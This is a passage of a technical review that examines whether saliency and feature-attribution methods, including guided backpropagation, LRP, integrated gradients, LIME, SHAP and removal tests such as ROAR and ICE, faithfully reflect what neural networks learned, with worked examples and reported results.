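In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) compared the three rules on the image network VGG-16. The plain gradient gave noisy maps that changed with the class, while DeconvNet and guided backpropagation gave clean maps that hardly changed. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes was much larger for the plain gradient than for the other two.

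### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

To explain this, Nie and colleagues analysed a small network with random weights. It has one layer of N convolutional filters, followed by ReLU units and an output layer. Each filter w responds to a small patch y of the image, and V is the weight from that response to the class score. The map for one patch is proportional to

Σ h(V)·w, over the filters with w·y > 0,

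where h(V) is V for the plain gradient and max(V, 0) for guided backpropagation.

Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average, so their mean points in the direction of y. The plain gradient multiplies them by values of V that are as often negative as positive, and they cancel out to noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive values, so the average term approaches

(c²/2π)·y/‖y‖,

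where c is the standard deviation of the random weights. Adding up the patches redraws the image, whatever the class and without any training. Nie and colleagues describe the result as approximately the input itself, and they acknowledge that Leon Sixt found an error in their proof. The formula keeps each patch's direction but not its length, so dim patches come back as strongly as bright ones.

This works with a realistic number of filters only if the patches are small. For colour patches of 3 × 3 pixels, an error below 0.1 requires at most about 1,000 filters. A fully connected network, where every unit receives the whole image, gave a worse picture with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

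Trained filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, so the saliency map recovers only part of the image. The theory is weaker for trained networks. To explain why the map still doesn't depend on the class, the paper notes that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similar histograms of weights, and infers that their maps are nearly the same. But two units can have the same histogram of weights and still respond most strongly to different inputs.

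The experiments are more convincing. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the fully connected layers random weights, the guided map barely changed. They also imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". The plain gradient changed a lot, while the guided map stayed almost the same.

### How later layers lose their influence

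In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same problem in a wider family of methods. Many of these pass "relevance" back through the network instead of a gradient. Under the z⁺ rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use this rule.

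Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every vector onto the same line. The class then affects only the scale of the map, and normalising the map for display removes this difference in scale.

For example, suppose that each layer has two units and uses the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Starting with all the relevance on "cat" or all of it on "dog" gives these maps:

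| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

After four layers, the maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. If we change the 0.4 to −0.4, they are still almost at right angles at that point. Negative relevance can therefore preserve the difference between classes.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come to full convergence. In VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed each back to the input, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, using 200 images. Nearly all the modified rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

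There were two exceptions. The first, a version of LRP, equals gradient × input in ReLU networks, so it doesn't have this problem. The second, DeepLIFT, passes back differences from a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

Guided backpropagation needs a separate explanation, because blocking negative gradients is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a theory that covers it without requiring non-negative matrices.

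Some repairs make the maps depend on the class without removing the cause of the problem. One combination of LRP rules uses gradient × input for the fully connected layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. With this combination, the later layers of VGG-16 could brighten or darken whole regions of the map but not change the details within them. Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps may be good enough for some uses, such as locating signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features predict the diagnosis. The maps are a poor choice for explaining why a network chose "cat" over "dog" for a photograph that shows both.

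### Randomizing the weights and the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this concern into two general tests. The weight randomization test compares a trained network's maps with those from the same network after its weights are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and also one at a time. The label randomization test compares maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a map stays the same, it can't help someone find out what the network learned.

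"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and randomized the network's weights in 17 stages. It also tested a convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The saliency methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Two others were Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map.

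They measured similarity in four ways:

- the rank correlation of the attributions with their signs
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- SSIM, an index of structural similarity between two images
- the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps

To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise and found values close to zero.

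Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it. Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM was among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so two of them can have similar structure even when they differ in content.

The maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed a recognisable bird after several stages of randomization, and their absolute values stayed highly correlated with those of the original maps. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

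Multiplying the gradient by the input can by itself produce a high correlation between the absolute values of two maps and a low one between their signed values. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black (value 0) and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps give every black pixel an attribution of 0. If the order of the remaining pixels is random, the rank correlation is about 0.98 for absolute values and about 0 for signed values. A high unsigned correlation may therefore mean only that both maps come from the same image.

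For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the training set. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and those from Grad-CAM became more fragmented. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, many signs changed but the digit remained visible.

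This result is harder to interpret than the weight test's. A network that memorises random labels for digits must still tell the images apart by their strokes, since the background is the same in every image. A map that highlights the digit could therefore be faithful to both this network and one trained on the true labels.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. A saliency map that outlines the object is therefore little evidence of what the model learned, because an edge detector can produce a similar outline without access to the model.

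A saliency map's resemblance to an edge map doesn't by itself show that the method fails. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up their outputs. The true gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. Even the plain gradient, which passes the weight test, therefore shows edges in this network.

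Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code behind the original results kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. Nie and colleagues had already found that randomizing VGG-16's first convolutional layer blurs the guided map. Both papers independently support the finding that the later layers hardly matter, but the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether is false.

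### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images influences the result. An MNIST image contains only one digit. If even a random network responds mainly to the digit, its correct saliency map will resemble that of a trained network. ImageNet photographs, with one centred object, may have the same problem.

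They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In the first, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. The third task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. A ResNet18 network reached about 77% accuracy on this task.

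Guided backpropagation passed all of these tests. Its maps differed from those of random networks, and in the tasks with two objects they highlighted the relevant one. The plain gradient did equally well. The evidence is example images, not similarity scores over a whole test set, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided maps never reflect what a network has learned.

The result is compatible with the theory of Sixt and colleagues. Training on the espresso task can change the convolutional layers so that they no longer respond to baboons, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers. A stricter test would compare the maps for both objects from a single network that recognises both. Sixt and colleagues did this kind of test for LRP with the z⁺ rule, using a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were almost identical.

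Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that an explanation must depend on the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable. A failure on MNIST or ImageNet therefore doesn't rule out a method for every task, but it does show that a clear outline on those images is poor evidence of what the network learned.

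Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), reported that the conclusions for images don't carry over directly to text. One reason may be how gradient × input computes scores. A black pixel always gets 0, but a word's score is usually a sum over the hundreds of numbers in its embedding. With random gradients, that sum can be positive or negative for any word, so the map has no fixed outline to preserve. The warning about recognisable shapes therefore applies mainly to images, but an explanation must depend on the model's weights in both cases.

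### What randomizing from the top preserves

The cumulative test randomises layers starting from the output, so the lower layers are intact at first. Binder and colleagues criticise this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022) because large activations in the lower layers tend to remain influential whatever the weights in later layers.

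Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 on a dog and another has 1 on the grass. The output weights are drawn at random from the same normal distribution with mean zero. A channel's contribution is its weight times its activation, so the dog contributes more than the grass, in absolute size, in (2/π)·arctan(10) ≈ 94% of draws. A faithful map of the randomized network should usually still highlight the dog.

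In half of the draws, however, the dog's contribution is negative. The objection is therefore a valid defence of maps that keep their outline, but not of maps that keep their signs. This is consistent with the split result for integrated gradients and gradient × input, whose signs changed immediately. The objection does not justify using guided backpropagation to compare classes, because that method discards negative evidence.

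Another weakness of the test is that a method returning new random numbers on every run would pass it perfectly, with a similarity of about zero. Ranking methods by how much their maps change would put this useless method at or near the top, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

Hedström and colleagues (2024) responded with two revised tests in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One averages the explanations over noisy copies of the input, so that noise in the maps affects the score less. The other randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it requires neither a similarity measure nor an order in which to randomize the layers. But even a map that was unfaithful to the original model can become more complex after randomization.

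### Random networks as a statistical control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends the comparison to methods that look for information inside a network. In its demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews were fed to BERT, a language model, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing about language. Some components of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

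The two results have different causes. Among 500 correlations between unrelated variables, about 25 will be significant at the 5% level by chance, and a correction for multiple comparisons removes most of them. The probe can succeed without a chance correlation, because random layers can preserve information about which words a sentence contains. A probe can use this information even if the network computes nothing related to sentiment.

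The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with B random versions of it. The analysis produces a score for each one, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21 ≈ 0.048. Every layer of the trained BERT model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The final layers of the small language model Pythia-160M represented the locations of places better than those of its random versions, though much of that information was already in its word embeddings.

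None of these experiments tested saliency maps. For feature attribution, the paper suggests scoring a method by the correlation between its attributions and the effects of interventions. This has a serious drawback. The formula requires comparing each random network's map with that same network's behaviour, so a perfectly faithful method would score 1 on the trained network and on every random one, giving p = 1. To test whether a map depends on what the model learned, a developer could instead compare the random networks' maps with the effects of interventions on the trained network. A faithful method should then score clearly higher with the trained network's own map.

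### Preferences for words and positions

Text explanations can have patterns that are unrelated to the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such patterns by training BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, and another contained different orders of the same punctuation marks. Since no token or position could help predict the labels, the models performed at around chance.

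For each test sequence, Kamp and colleagues recorded the token with the highest attribution. They combined the results from ten training runs and measured how far the distribution was from uniform. On their scale, 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. The table gives the results for BERT first and ModernBERT second:

| Method | Position preference, full stops and commas | Word preference, punctuation marks |
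|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.22 |

The plain gradient had the strongest preferences here, and on ModernBERT it strongly favoured the first token. It passes the weight randomization test on images, so passing that test does not rule out such a bias. The preferences also varied by model. On the punctuation marks, ModernBERT had a lower average position preference than BERT (0.06 compared with 0.30) but a higher word preference (0.29 compared with 0.19).

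Kamp and colleagues attribute these preferences to the explanation method because the data contain no useful cues. That reason is not sufficient, since a model can respond strongly to the first token even when doing so doesn't help it. The uniform distribution reflects what the data justify, which may differ from what the model does. Differences between methods on the same model are better evidence that the method contributes, although a method that measures a slope and one that compares the input with a reference can give different results and both be correct.

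They also found that the method most unlike the others was usually the furthest from uniform. This was true in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for words. This is weak support for trusting the majority, because if most methods are close to uniform, a method far from them will also be far from uniform.

A second experiment used models that had learned to recognise texts describing causes and effects, with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.98. Each text had three sentences of the same class, and Kamp and colleagues included all six possible orders. If the explanation follows the same sentence, each position should rank first in a third of cases. With BERT, the explanations somewhat favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. With ModernBERT, the preference on causal texts was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. Where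 sentence order doesn't affect the meaning, a developer can run the same check on a deployed model by reordering the sentences and seeing whether the highlight moves with the sentence it marked.

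## Tests against planted features and removed inputs

Reordering sentences shows whether a highlight follows the text, but not whether the model relied on the highlighted sentence. To test that, a researcher needs independent knowledge of what the model used. The researcher can plant a cue in the training data or write the model by hand, so that the right explanation is known in advance. The researcher can also remove the parts of the input that an explanation scored highly and measure how far the output falls.

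### A planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network reached 97% accuracy on skies and bamboo forests with no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They explained 190 images with 15 methods and used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the resulting maps with two answer keys. The first key puts all the relevance on the background and none on the animal. The second weights the first key by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. The table shows seven of the methods. VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

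| Method | Similarity to first key | Similarity to second key |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Random maps score close to zero, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods identify the planted background. But the two methods that score lowest against the first key score highest against the second. The second key comes partly from the method being tested, so a method scores well if adding the animal hardly changes its map of the background. An edge detector could do that without using the model. The scores also don't show how the maps would look for a network that ignored the background.

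Attribution maps did not help identify wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared maps of the same training images from a network that had learned the right label and one that had learned the wrong label. The two maps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method.

### Cues the developer does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would alert a developer who, unlike the researchers in the bird experiment, did not know where to look. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

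They first checked that each model relied on its cue. They took images without the cue that the model had put in other classes, added the cue, and counted how many moved to the cue's class. If 180 of 200 images move, the score is 0.90. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as "spurious", and one with scores below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as "normal". They then made three comparisons:

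- **Known cue:** on images with the cue, does the spurious model's map highlight the cue and nothing else?
- **Unknown cue:** on images without the cue, does the spurious model's map differ from the normal model's?
- **False alarm:** on images with the cue, does the normal model's map look like the spurious model's?

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could find the tag and the stripes when the cue was known, but did worse on the blur. They also raised false alarms, indicating that a normal model used a cue when it did not. When the cue was unknown, no method conclusively exposed the spurious model. This includes influence functions and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a user-defined concept.

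The unknown-cue comparison is a hard test for an explanation. If an X-ray has no tag, both models may judge it by the same bones, and two faithful maps would then look alike. The choice of images would be at fault, but a developer who doesn't know about the cue has no reason to look for X-rays with tags.

A developer who suspects that the model relies on the tag hardly needs a map, because they can measure that reliance directly by pasting the tag onto 200 X-rays and counting how many predictions change.

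*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It compares explanations of spurious and non-spurious models. A difference between the two shows that the explanations contain information about the cue, but a developer usually has to recognise the problem without a clean model for comparison.

### Making sure that the model needs the cue

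A planted cue reliably shows what an explanation should highlight only if the model can't do well without the cue. One way to ensure this is to assign the labels at random and then plant a cue that matches them in 90% of the images. With two equally common classes, a model that ignores the cue can't beat 50% accuracy on new images, so a model that reaches 90% must be using it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that the correct attribution was known. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (the parts of a text that a model selects as its basis) and found several deficiencies. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary of these results, attribution methods were ineffective for cues that are not visible. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*,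 planted features whose relative importance was known and found that some methods were more likely than others to overrate unimportant features.

The simplest planted cue in text is a single word that always appears with one label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), by Bastings and colleagues, shows that a method that finds such a cue may not help with more complex ones. The best method also depends on the task. If the label depends on whether "first" comes before "second", word scores can identify the two words but can't show that their order matters.

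### Models with a known formula

A researcher who writes the model as well as the data knows what the model computes. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) used models that are sums of separate terms, such as f = x₁² + x₂, so the correct contribution of each feature is the value of its term. When a term combined several features, they compared its value with the sum of the scores the explainer gave those features.

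The tests used 2,000 such generated formulas, as well as additive models trained on real data. Error is the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, where 0 means the same proportions and 1 means a right angle. On the generated formulas, every explainer's error grew with the number of features and interactions. LIME failed to return an explanation for many of the harder formulas, so its average error looks lower than it should.

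On three tabular datasets, LIME's error was 0.71 to 0.95 for models made of smooth curves and 0.06 to 0.19 for additive neural networks. SHAP's error never exceeded 0.003. On small images of digits, LIME's error was 0.25 and SHAP's was 0.05.

SHAP has an advantage in this comparison by design, because its exact attributions for such sums differ from the true terms only by each term's average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing, so any remaining error comes from SHAP's approximations. LIME estimates slopes, and they multiply each slope by the feature's value. In the formula above, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 9, both features contribute 9. The slopes are 6 and 1, so a perfect tangent gives contributions of 18 and 9, an error of 0.05. The surrogate also has an intercept of −9, which the comparison doesn't assign to any feature.

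Some of LIME's error therefore comes from comparing a slope with a total. But errors of 0.7 or more are much larger than the one in this example, and whatever their cause, they would badly mislead a user who reads LIME's bars as contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no".

### Hand-built molecular models

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 neural networks by hand. Each network receives a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules, including many that resembled the motif without containing it. So if an explanation highlights the wrong atoms, it can't be because the network learned a shortcut.

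Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network's last step, which combines the evidence from all atoms. One takes the maximum over the atoms, and the other outputs 1 if any atom signals the motif and 0 otherwise. They scored explanations by AUROC, the probability that an explanation ranks a random atom in the motif above a random atom outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Mean AUROC, maximum | Mean AUROC, capped output |
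|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The last two methods were designed for graph networks, yet they did little better than guessing. For molecules without the motif, almost every explanation correctly highlighted no atoms.

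A two-input model with a capped output reproduces the errors of both gradient methods. Let f = min(1, a(1 + b)), where a is an atom of the motif, b is its neighbour, and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output is 1 whenever a is present, so b never changes the output for a real molecule. When both are present, a(1 + b) is 2, which is above the cap, so both derivatives are 0 and the gradient can't rank the atoms.

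Integrated gradients starts from a = b = 0 and raises both to 1 together. When both equal α, the uncapped value is α + α², which reaches the cap of 1 at α ≈ 0.618. Until then, the derivative with respect to b is α, so b receives an attribution of 0.618²/2 ≈ 0.19 and a receives the remaining 0.81. The neighbour, b, receives about a fifth of the total because it affects the output when atoms are only partly present, although real atoms are always either present or absent.

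Matuszek and colleagues traced real errors to the same mechanism. For one motif, integrated gradients ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15% of molecules. For another, it did so in just two molecules, and in one of them it ranked a carbon outside the motif above part of the motif. They then added redundant layers to a third network. These layers passed signals between neighbouring atoms but changed no predictions in a check on a million molecules. Integrated gradients had ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested before the change, but did so in 7.6% afterwards, although the mean AUROC was still 0.97.

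The errors with the maximum are harder to judge. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient follows only one copy. If each copy has two atoms and the molecule has six others, only two of the four motif atoms get any credit, and the AUROC is 0.75. The answer key includes both copies, but deleting either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged. Even with a network written by hand, the test requires a definition of what it means for an atom to matter.

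Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods, and they make no claim about how often trained networks cause the same errors.

### Removing the highest-scored pixels

Most deployed models have no known correct explanation to compare an attribution map against. A removal test instead replaces pixels in order of their attribution and averages the fall in the class score over the steps. If the map is faithful, the average fall should be large when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and small when the least relevant are replaced first.

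In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked whether tests that replace pixels in order of relevance agree. They compared the plain gradient, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition, SHAP and an edge detector, using one network and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When they replaced the most relevant pixels first, gradient × input did best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with a random colour. When they replaced the least relevant pixels first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best.

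Tomsett and colleagues attribute part of the reversal to how the removed pixels were replaced. An edge detector gives low scores to flat areas of colour, and repainting those removes little information. Repainting the pixels along an edge in the average colour only changes its contrast, so the edge stays visible. Another part comes from negative attributions. Gradient × input and SHAP rank evidence against the class as least relevant, so those pixels are removed first. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%, both methods beat a random order.

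The tests also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the orders are random. The highest alpha for any version of the tests was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The method with the best average score may therefore give a worse map than another method for a particular image.

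For SHAP, the falls in score under the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large fall is good in one order and bad in the other. Unless the paper reversed one of the signs, the correlation therefore suggests that some images lose their score quickly whichever pixels are removed first, not that the two tests agree.

Tomsett and colleagues present their results as proof that removal tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the planted-cue experiment with a new family of "trend tests", and the same variant of integrated gradients scored best on both the trend tests and SSIM. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single model with a planted cue.

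### Retraining after removal

When hundreds of pixels in a photograph are greyed out, the class score may fall because the network has lost evidence for the class or because it wasn't trained on images like this. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, proposes a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

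1. Explain every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs that could lower its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. In a check on artificial data that removed the informative features last, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

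If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous. The paper notes that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. For example, a credit model might use only the first of the two columns in the form that records income twice. A correct explanation ranks that column first, but once it is removed, the new model learns to use the other column and is just as accurate, so ROAR doesn't reward the correct explanation. Like conditional importance, ROAR measures what a feature adds to the data, not how much the original model used it.

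Neighbouring pixels are redundant in the same way. A network can often infer a single missing pixel from those around it, but not the middle of a missing patch. ROAR may therefore favour smooth maps, which remove whole patches, over speckled ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides evidence of this on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA. Once smoothed, the InputIBA maps did as well as Grad-CAM's.

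*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports the same bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related benchmark, ROAD. The outline of the removed pixels may also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped gap still looks like a bird. The retrained network could then stay accurate even though the explanation had found the right pixels.

ROAR is also limited in practice because it requires training many networks. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular map is faithful.

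### Comparing highlighted words with random words

Removal tests on text need a control, because deleting almost any words changes a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size. They keep the top 20% of the tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts, which they call retrieval infill. They then calculate how much of the prediction survives:

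retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text).

The win rate is the share of 50 random sets that retain less than the highlighted set.

In one example, the model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

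| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Positive score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11/0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Basu and Chakraborty call the first result faithful and the second weakly faithful, although their own scale counts anything above 60% as faithful. The example is also so short that ties lower the win rate. If each word is one token, five words make only ten possible pairs, so about 10% of random draws will pick the highlighted pair itself, which doesn't count as a win. Even the best pair would therefore win only about 90% of the time, and an arbitrary pair about 45%. Such ties become rare in longer texts.

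The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: predicting the sentiment of short film reviews, the sentiment of long ones, the topic of news items, and whether one sentence follows from another (inference). The explanations were the plain gradient and the model's attention weights averaged over all layers, giving 56 combinations of model, task and explanation.

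With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 cases, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as worse than random. The plain gradient accounts for 14 of these. For the "gorgeous" phrase, one model's gradient picked the word "a" and beat none of the random sets under deletion or infill.

Of the 18 win rates below 50%, nine are at least 45%, and only two are below 40%. For a win rate of 34%, the paper gives a 95% interval of 5.5 points on either side, so many of the 18 can't be told apart from chance. If every explanation were a random ranking, about 28 of the 56 win rates would fall below 50%. The result is evidence that many explanations do no better than random words, but it is weaker evidence that they do worse.

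The lowest win rate, 29.5%, came from the gradient of GPT-2 on the inference task. It ranged from 15% to 69% when Basu and Chakraborty varied the wording of the prompt. GPT-2's accuracy was 31% to 34%, about what guessing would achieve with three possible answers. An explanation of a guess can still be faithful, but this result provides little evidence about models that can do the task.

Switching from deletion to infill changed some results completely. The table shows win rates for attention.

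| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, inference | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, short reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |

The first row shows the largest gap, at 44 points, and most gaps were much smaller. The switch moved five of the 28 attention results across 55%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence. On the shorter texts, deletion usually gave the higher win rate, with a median gap of 1.7 points.

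Neither version is correct, because both produce text that nobody would write. Deletion leaves fragments, and infill produces strings such as "gorgeous a seductive an". Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as uncertainty about the explanation. The evidence is stronger if the two agree, but they could still share a fault, because each removes or replaces 80% of the text.

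The tests of LIME and integrated gradients used only BERT, a smaller model, so the count of 18 doesn't cover either method. On short reviews, LIME's words were significantly better than random words for 11.4% of the texts, and integrated gradients' words were significantly better for none. On long reviews, the figure was zero for both methods and 57.4% for the plain gradient.

ICE also gives evidence that faithfulness and plausibility differ. For three of the language models, the win rate was almost uncorrelated with how well the highlighted words matched the words people had marked as reasons.

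### Whether a good score means a useful method

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that benchmarks for attribution methods rarely show that the methods are useful in practice. Many of the tests above are open to this objection. A high AUROC on hand-built molecules or a large fall after deleting pixels doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone find a fault in a model.

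Both planted-cue experiments also tested people. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model. With the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. Most participants said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, which is the best evidence here that maps can help people notice a planted cue. But with integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models, and some participants recommended the faulty model with every type of map.

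The 2022 study had 200 participants and a control group who saw only the model's predictions. SmoothGrad, TCAV and a ranking of training examples were all ineffective for detecting the model's reliance on cues when participants had not been warned about possible cues. Only TCAV helped those who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible.

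## How people misread these explanations

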